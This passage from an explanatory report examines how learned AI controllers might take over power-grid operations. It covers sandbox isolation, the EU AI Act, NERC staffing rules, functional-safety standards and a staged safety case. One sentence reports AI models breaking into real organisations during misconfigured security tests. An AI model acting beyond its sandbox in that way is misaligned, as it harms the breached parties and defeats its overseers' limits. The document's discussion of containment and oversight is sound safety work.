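A wider choice can do harm if companies occasionally choose badly. In an invented example, a company picks among options in proportion to their weights, which are 1 for the best option and 0.01 for each poor one. With ten poor options, it chooses badly about 9 per cent of the time, and with 100, half the time. Tapia and colleagues name a non-zero chance of inefficient decisions as one of the conditions for the decline, along with unrestricted actions and a large share of AI users.

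According to RAND's summary of the work, companies without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves by companies with it. In the working paper, the companies without AI were also useful as a buffer that slowed the effects of other companies' poor decisions. If that is right, trials with a few AI users could go well partly because most companies do not yet have AI.

The evidence is preliminary. RAND circulated the paper for informal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues say that other algorithms might not have the same problem. The welfare formula does not include voltages or line limits, so a lower score does not mean a blackout. Still, they suggest limiting the actions that AI may choose from, which is also what makes a remedial action scheme possible to check.

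Advisory systems in neighbouring control rooms could interfere with one another as automatic schemes do, even if every operator checks carefully. If each digital twin is run as though the neighbouring control room will change nothing, each simulation shows the proposed action to be safe and both operators approve. To prevent this, the control rooms would have to share their proposed actions before carrying them out.

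### Keeping the test twin away from the live grid

RAND recommends that regulators set up "sandboxes" where companies can test AI before using it on the grid, and require companies to report where they use it. A sandbox is safe only if nothing inside it can send a command to real equipment.

A realistic digital twin makes such an accident easier because it uses the same breaker names and command formats as the real grid, so a command that is valid in the test is also valid on the real grid. If a technician copies the wrong network address into the test system, an instruction to open a simulated breaker may open the real one. The diagrams in NREL's slides include a path for commands as well as one for measurements. An orchestrator that writes its own programs adds to the risk, because engineers cannot list in advance every connection it might try to make.

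This kind of mistake has already happened outside the power industry. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

It is safer to send measurements from the control room to the digital twin through a device that physically cannot carry data the other way. Telling the software that it is in a test is not enough, and neither is a setting that someone can change by accident. The twin has its own accounts and passwords, none of which work on the live system. Engineers review any result before transferring it by a separate route. Before the first test, they try to send a harmless command out of the twin and confirm that nothing arrives.

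Isolation must cover displays too. If a simulated alarm appeared on a live screen, an operator might disconnect a healthy line even though no software had sent a command. The one-way device also doesn't stop corrupted measurements from reaching the twin along with good ones. Walter and colleagues list the deliberate corruption of training data among the risks of AI.

These precautions conflict with the view of Liu and David that a true twin must be able to control the system it mirrors. A company that wanted both would need one copy for testing, with no path for commands, and another for operation, which could send a command only after approval. The copies would have to stay identical in every respect that affects the result, because passing tests on last month's copy does not show that a controller would pass them on today's. Engineers would also have to test the command path, which the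 isolated copy lacks, by connecting the real control equipment to a simulated grid.

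## Laws and safety standards for handing over control

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law that could apply to a learned grid controller. Its strictest requirements apply to uses it classes as "high-risk". Annex III lists these uses, including AI systems intended as "safety components" in managing and operating the electricity supply. How European law treats a grid controller therefore depends mostly on whether it counts as a safety component.

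The AI Act does not cover automation that only follows fixed rules. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would therefore not apply to the relays that opened a healthy line in Chile, but a neural network doing the same job would meet the definition of an AI system.

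The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. A company that follows "harmonised" standards can presume compliance with the matching parts of the Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

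A controller already in service on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. If its intended users are public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change, because the Act's usual test is whether the change was planned for in the first assessment, and an older controller would never have had one.

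### A definition that may miss the main controller

As amended, the Act treats a component as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which matter for a grid controller. One excludes AI used solely for non-safety tasks, such as improving performance, and the other reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

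On that wording, a controller that could black out a city seems to qualify even if its purpose is to save money. But the European Union's *Recital 55* describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. A fire alarm in a data centre fits, because the data centre runs without it. A controller that relieves overloads within seconds may not fit, because once a system operator has relied on it to raise the flows on its lines, the grid needs the controller to function.

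A literal reading of the recital would exclude the most important controller on the grid but include a less important device that backs it up. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but a recital cannot override an article. The definition's second route and the new paragraph on dangerous failures are therefore better grounds for deciding, and both favour including the controller.

Official guidance has not settled the matter because it is still in draft. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published draft guidelines in May 2026 for consultation until 23 July, and the Florence School of Regulation expects the final version by the end of the year. Under the infrastructure chapter of the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), AI is a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions, which include detecting dangerous situations,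 limiting harm and supervising another safety system. AI that only optimises cost or efficiency does not qualify.

The products chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) takes a broader view of safety components. Software that improves the efficiency of a gas appliance can be a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A congestion controller that moves power cheaply by running lines near their limits is the same kind of case, but the infrastructure chapter gives no similar example for electricity.

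Two other parts of the infrastructure chapter could exclude grid controllers. First, the European Commission concentrates on physical harm to people and on the physical integrity of the infrastructure, but a blackout can leave every line and power station intact. Second, the Commission asks assessors to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. An assessor might count ordinary line protection as a backup, even though it protects a line by disconnecting it, and such disconnections spread the 2003 blackout.

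The examples are hard to reconcile. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page accompanying the draft, counts software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability, but excludes software that detects them for an operator to check. It also excludes a tool that warns the control room of outages, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. That reasoning leaves out missed warnings. On the day of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms for most of the afternoon.

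Companies cannot avoid the rules by having a person approve each action, because the Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III. The Commission also treats linked AI modules with a shared high-risk purpose as one system, so splitting a controller into an adviser and an actuator would not avoid the rules either. An exemption covers narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects it to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than such a task (*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026).

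The company using the system must also be designated a critical entity by its government. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national system operator and unregulated at a small local network company. That is reasonable for one small network, but the draft does not address the risk when a thousand small network companies buy the same software and share its faults.

The industry and its critics disagree about how wide the definition should be. Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, asked for a definition limited to AI with a direct effect on safety, to avoid unnecessary compliance costs. The Florence School of Regulation reports that others consider the definition too narrow already, because it could leave out AI that manages customers' demand. The industry's argument is persuasive for a demand forecast that an operator can ignore, but much weaker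 for software that sends commands.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The company that develops a high-risk controller, or has it developed, is its provider and must meet seven sets of requirements. A system operator that builds its own controller is both provider and user.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for a grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and keep the assessment up to date | Include faults such as a wrong line status, and repeat tests as the grid changes |
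| 10: Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing | Add simulated emergencies, and check plants' trip settings instead of assuming that they follow the rules |
| 11: Documentation | Give authorities the information to judge compliance | Describe the digital twin used for training and its known errors |
| 12: Logging | Record events automatically | Save the measurements behind each action so that investigators can replay it |
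| 13: Instructions | Explain what the system can and cannot do | List the grid conditions in which it must not act |
| 14: Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Make sure that stopping it leaves every wind farm in a known, safe state |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and withstand errors and attacks | Test it with false measurements and provide a fallback |

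Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve every action. If a controller acts in 200 milliseconds, a person can oversee it only by watching its behaviour and switching it off before the next event. Article 14 could therefore allow bounded autonomy, but not full autonomy with no operator ready to step in.

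None of these articles sets a failure rate, and the Act sets no accuracy requirement for digital twins. A provider could properly document thousands of simulated tests that all used the wrong trip settings. Article 10 gives inspectors a reason to ask where those settings came from, but they would need to know enough about grids to do so.

### Rules that assume people are in the control room

In North America, NERC's standard PER-003 requires the organisations that balance, operate and oversee the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. Software cannot hold a certificate, even if it could pass the exam that Choi and colleagues proposed as a benchmark. Another standard, PER-005, requires training for the tasks that these operators perform.

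Other duties assume that a human operator is on duty. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing operating instructions, which NERC defines as commands from operating personnel. Emergency plans under EOP-011 must provide for operator-controlled load shedding.

These standards allow software to act. Remedial action schemes and automatic generation control already send commands without approval, while a company with certified staff on shift remains responsible. Bounded autonomy can fit the same arrangement, but an unstaffed control room would violate PER-003.

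A company could follow the wording of PER-003 and still defeat its purpose by keeping one certified person in the room who watches software run the grid and has not handled an overload for years. The standard governs who fills the position but does not set how many decisions that person makes. Regulators who allow more autonomy would also have to require handover tests like those described for advisory systems.

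The EU's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation similarly requires each transmission system operator to train and certify the employees who run its grid in real time. An operator therefore could not remove its control-room staff merely because a controller complied with the AI Act.

### Security guidance and the British approach

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies in several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as breakers and turbines. The agencies set out four principles: understand the AI, consider whether it suits the task, govern and test it, and build in oversight and fail-safe behaviour.

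The agencies consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions in operational technology. They also favour designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back into it. An advisory system can work that way, but an autonomous controller needs a path to send commands into the network, so it cannot use the most secure design. A system operator can reduce the risk by fitting that path with a simple device that accepts only a short list of commands.

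The guidance is not binding, and neither is *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, which Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published in May 2025. Ofgem wants companies to use AI safely, securely, fairly and in an environmentally sustainable way, and to match their safeguards to the risk. It relies on existing licences and laws for enforcement. This approach lets a company use a demand forecast without much paperwork, but it gives no test for when a controller may act alone.

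### Integrity levels and learned software

Engineers in other industries use a more exact approach called functional safety, which covers automatic functions that prevent accidents, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard. Its general standard, IEC 61508, divides these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously or more than about once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates.

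| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the top of the range | Failure-free time needed to demonstrate this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 34,000 years |

The last column applies the earlier rule for failure-free operation and shows why nobody demonstrates the higher levels by running a system and waiting to see whether it fails. For hardware, engineers combine the known failure rates of components to estimate the failure rate of the whole. Software does not wear out, and the same input can trigger the same mistake every time, so IEC 61508 controls software mainly through the development process. Developers write a specification, trace each requirement to a piece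 of code, review the code and measure how much of it their tests cover. Higher levels call for stricter methods.

These methods work poorly for neural networks. No requirement corresponds to any single one of a network's millions of parameters. Its code may perform the same multiplications for every input, so one test can run every line while revealing almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. The second recommendation would rule out a controller that keeps learning in service.

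ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no sufficient methods are known. The report also sorts uses of AI by how much the AI affects safety, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on one.

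One of the categories in between covers AI that is outside the safety function but can make that function necessary more often. This category suits a congestion controller well. Suppose line protection fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If a controller causes one overload a year that protection must clear, protection will fail to clear one every 100 years on average. If a retrained version causes ten a year, that becomes one every ten years, even though the protection is unchanged.

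TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it. ISO and IEC planned a follow-up, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard. TS 22440 could give assessors a common list of questions, but they would still need evidence from the particular grid.

### A safety case for one controller

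The AI Act sets no failure rate and IEC 61508 is poorly suited to learned software, so a system operator needs another way to argue that handing over control is safe. One option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. The argument is easier to make if it does not depend on the controller making the right decisions.

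Suppose the learned controller from the earlier example has the job of relieving overloaded lines in one area. It may cut the output of ten named wind farms by up to 20 megawatts each, or 200 in total, but it may not switch lines or substations. After a cut, it must wait 15 minutes before restoring any output, because with only a limit on size it could cut and restore 200 megawatts every few seconds and drive an oscillation across the grid.

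The controller's authority also depends on voltage. If the wind farms run at a fixed power factor of 0.98, as many Spanish plants did, cutting their output by 200 megawatts means they absorb about 40 megavars less. At the rate invented for the Spanish example, 4 kilovolts for every 100 megavars, voltage rises by 1.6 kilovolts. If the lowest voltage at which a nearby plant has ever tripped is 418 kilovolts, engineers could block the controller from making cuts when voltage is above 415 kilovolts. An alarm would then call the operator, who could connect a reactor before any cut.

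The fallback is a separate device with fixed rules. It reads temperature sensors on the lines instead of calculating how much they can carry, so a wrong limit in the digital twin does not affect it. If a line stays too hot for a minute, the device cuts the wind farms' output in a preset order, subject to the same limits on size and voltage. If the device also fails, ordinary protection disconnects the line, and the N-1 rule ensures the grid can survive the loss.

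The system operator's main claim is that a loss of supply is no more likely when this controller makes the cuts than when human operators make the same cuts. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The worst mistaken cut is harmless | Simulations of a 200-megawatt cut in a full year of grid conditions, using tested trip settings | The grid has at least 200 megawatts in reserve, and no other scheme uses it at the same moment |
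| Failing to act is harmless | Tests of the real fallback device connected to a simulated grid, then on a real line | The sensors are on the hottest part of the line |
| The twin predicts the effect of a cut | Measured changes in flow after real cuts | Results from small cuts hold for larger ones |
| The controller stops when its data are wrong | Tests with frozen readings, wrong line statuses and errors that agree with the model | At least one independent meter covers each line |
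| Operators can take over | Drills that begin in the middle of a busy shift | Staff keep practising after the controller takes over the routine work |

The first two claims matter most, because engineers can test them regardless of what the neural network has learned. This is the main reason to keep the controller's authority small.

The controller's reliability still matters because it determines how often the fallback has to work. Suppose the area has five overloads a week, or 260 a year, and the controller fails to relieve one in 100. The fallback then has to act 2.6 times a year. If it fails once in 100 attempts, an overload goes unrelieved about once in 38 years. This assumes that the controller and the fallback fail independently. If icy weather disables the temperature sensors and also causes the controller to make errors, overloads could go unrelieved much more often, so the safety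 case should include a test in those conditions.

### From replay to limited authority

The controller would qualify for authority in four stages. The figures in the table are illustrative. By the rule given earlier, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, and 60 support a claim that it is below about 5 per cent.

| Stage | Condition for advancing | Condition for withdrawal | After a change to the controller, twin or grid |
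|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | It makes none of 300 recorded overloads worse, using events that its developers had not seen | It proposes an action outside its authority | Repeat every event, and add any new ones |
| Shadow mode | It completes 12 months on live data and detects all 60 faults planted in a copy of the data feed | It misses a data fault or proposes a cut that breaks the N-1 rule | Start the 12 months again after retraining; run for one month after a corrected setting in the twin |
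| Advice | In 300 approved cuts, the flow changes by 80 to 120 per cent of the prediction, and operators reject at least nine in ten bad recommendations planted in a simulator | Predictions leave that range three times in a month, or operators do worse with the advice than without it | Repeat the prediction test for every wind farm that the change affects |
| Limited authority | It begins with two wind farms and cuts of 5 megawatts, and gets its full authority after 300 cuts without a breach | Independent meters disagree, a plant trips unexpectedly or the fallback fails a test | Return to advice until an assessor has reviewed the affected claims |

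Each withdrawal condition in the last stage should take effect automatically. Any operator on shift should also be able to withdraw the controller without giving a reason. If operators had to justify the decision first, they would hesitate when the display looks normal but something seems wrong.

The 300 replayed overloads are weaker evidence than 300 real cuts, because replay uses a model to estimate what happens after the controller acts, whereas meters record the effects of real cuts directly. All of these trials involve ordinary overloads, so they give almost no information about a cascade driven by high voltage. Protection against such a cascade has to come from the 415-kilovolt limit and the cap on the size of cuts.

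At five overloads a week, 300 cuts take about 14 months. The whole process therefore takes more than three years, with a year of shadow mode, 14 months of advice and 14 months of limited authority. A system operator could object that a growing area gains new solar plants every few months, so the controller might never finish the process.

That objection is serious, but engineers don't need to repeat every test after each change. A new solar plant affects the claims about voltage, mistaken cuts and predicted flows, but not the test of whether the controller detects frozen data. If the safety case records which evidence depends on which part of the grid, engineers can repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining, however, can alter the controller's response to any input, so a retrained controller should go back to replay. Having to repeat that stage gives the system operator a reason to retrain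 rarely.

Authority should also expire after 12 months even if nobody reports a change. In Spain and Chile, plants had settings that the system operator didn't know about, so a rule triggered only by reported changes would not have applied to them.

### Which conditions are already rules

Some of these conditions have a basis in law, but several apply only if the controller falls into the right legal category.

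| Condition | Basis |
|---|---|
| Logs, documentation, a way to stop the controller and a plan for failures | Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| A new assessment after a substantial change that the first one did not plan for | Article 43 of the AI Act, for the same systems |
| Independent review before service and after a change of logic, and checks for interactions with other schemes | PRC-012-2 in North America, for remedial action schemes |
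| A certified person on shift | PER-003 in North America and the 2017 guideline in the EU |
| The four stages in this order, the numbers of trials, the voltage limit, the separate temperature sensors, the return to advice and the 12-month expiry | Proposals with no basis in current rules |

A learned controller might not fall under PRC-012-2, NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, because NERC defines these schemes as detecting "predetermined" conditions. Engineers can list the conditions that trigger a fixed scheme, but a neural network's triggers come from its training. This makes a learned controller hard to review and could also exempt it from review. NERC could close this gap by basing the definition on what a scheme can do to the grid.

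Article 60 of the AI Act also lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them into service. Such a test may last six months and be extended once by another six, so it could not cover the 14 months of limited authority. The provider must also be able to reverse the system's decisions. This is another reason to begin with small cuts, because an operator can reverse a 5-megawatt cut in minutes but nobody can reverse a blackout.

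If a trial goes wrong, reporting duties also apply. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that critical entities must report within 24 hours any incident that disrupts essential services. Under the draft guidance, they must report an AI incident separately under the AI Act only if it involves a violation of fundamental rights. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but authorities could receive a report of a power cut with no details of the software that caused it. A safety case could require the system operator to send the controller's log as well.

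### Who approves and who pays

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI for infrastructure, including grid controllers, assess their own compliance without an outside body. National authorities can inspect the system later. They remain responsible for supervision even when one company develops both a general-purpose AI model and the grid software built on it, although the EU's AI Office usually supervises such combinations.

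A provider's own assessment is a weak basis for handing over control, because the provider may know the software well but not the trip settings of power plants that belong to other companies. A system operator that builds its own controller would also be judging its own work. The people who approve a controller need to be as independent as the leaders of the Iberian blackout investigation, who came from unaffected companies.

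A better arrangement would have the system operator write the safety case and remain responsible for the grid. An independent assessor with access to plant data would test the controller in a model that its developers did not build. Neighbouring system operators would check for interactions across their borders. The energy regulator would then decide whether the controller could move from advice to limited authority, where it no longer needs human approval. In North America, the reliability coordinator already reviews remedial action schemes and could act as the assessor if it had staff who understood machine learning.

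The law on compensation is less developed than the law on approval. The AI Act sets duties before an accident but does not decide who pays afterwards. The Florence School of Regulation explains that the EU withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI and instead extended its Product Liability Directive to software. Under that directive, a manufacturer that was not negligent can still owe compensation for a defective product. The directive does not cover damage to the electricity network itself, so a network owner would have to rely on national law, which varies by country.

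The directive protects individuals, not businesses. A person injured because a defective controller caused a blackout might have a claim against the software's manufacturer. A factory that lost a week's production would need another basis for a claim, such as a contract or negligence.

Proving negligence could be difficult, as Chile's regulator found when a court annulled its fines on members of the Coordinator's council. With a learned controller, responsibility could be spread even more widely. For example, a plant owner might declare the wrong trip setting, an engineer copy it into the twin, a developer train the controller in that twin, and a manager approve the result.

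A safety case can make liability easier to assign if it names a person or company responsible for each assumption. If the case assumes that a wind farm stays connected up to 435 kilovolts, the owner would sign a test result confirming this and accept liability if the setting later proved wrong. The system operator would be responsible for acting outside the approved conditions, and the developer for a controller that exceeded its authority. Companies could agree to these terms by contract before the first automatic cut, without waiting for new legislation.
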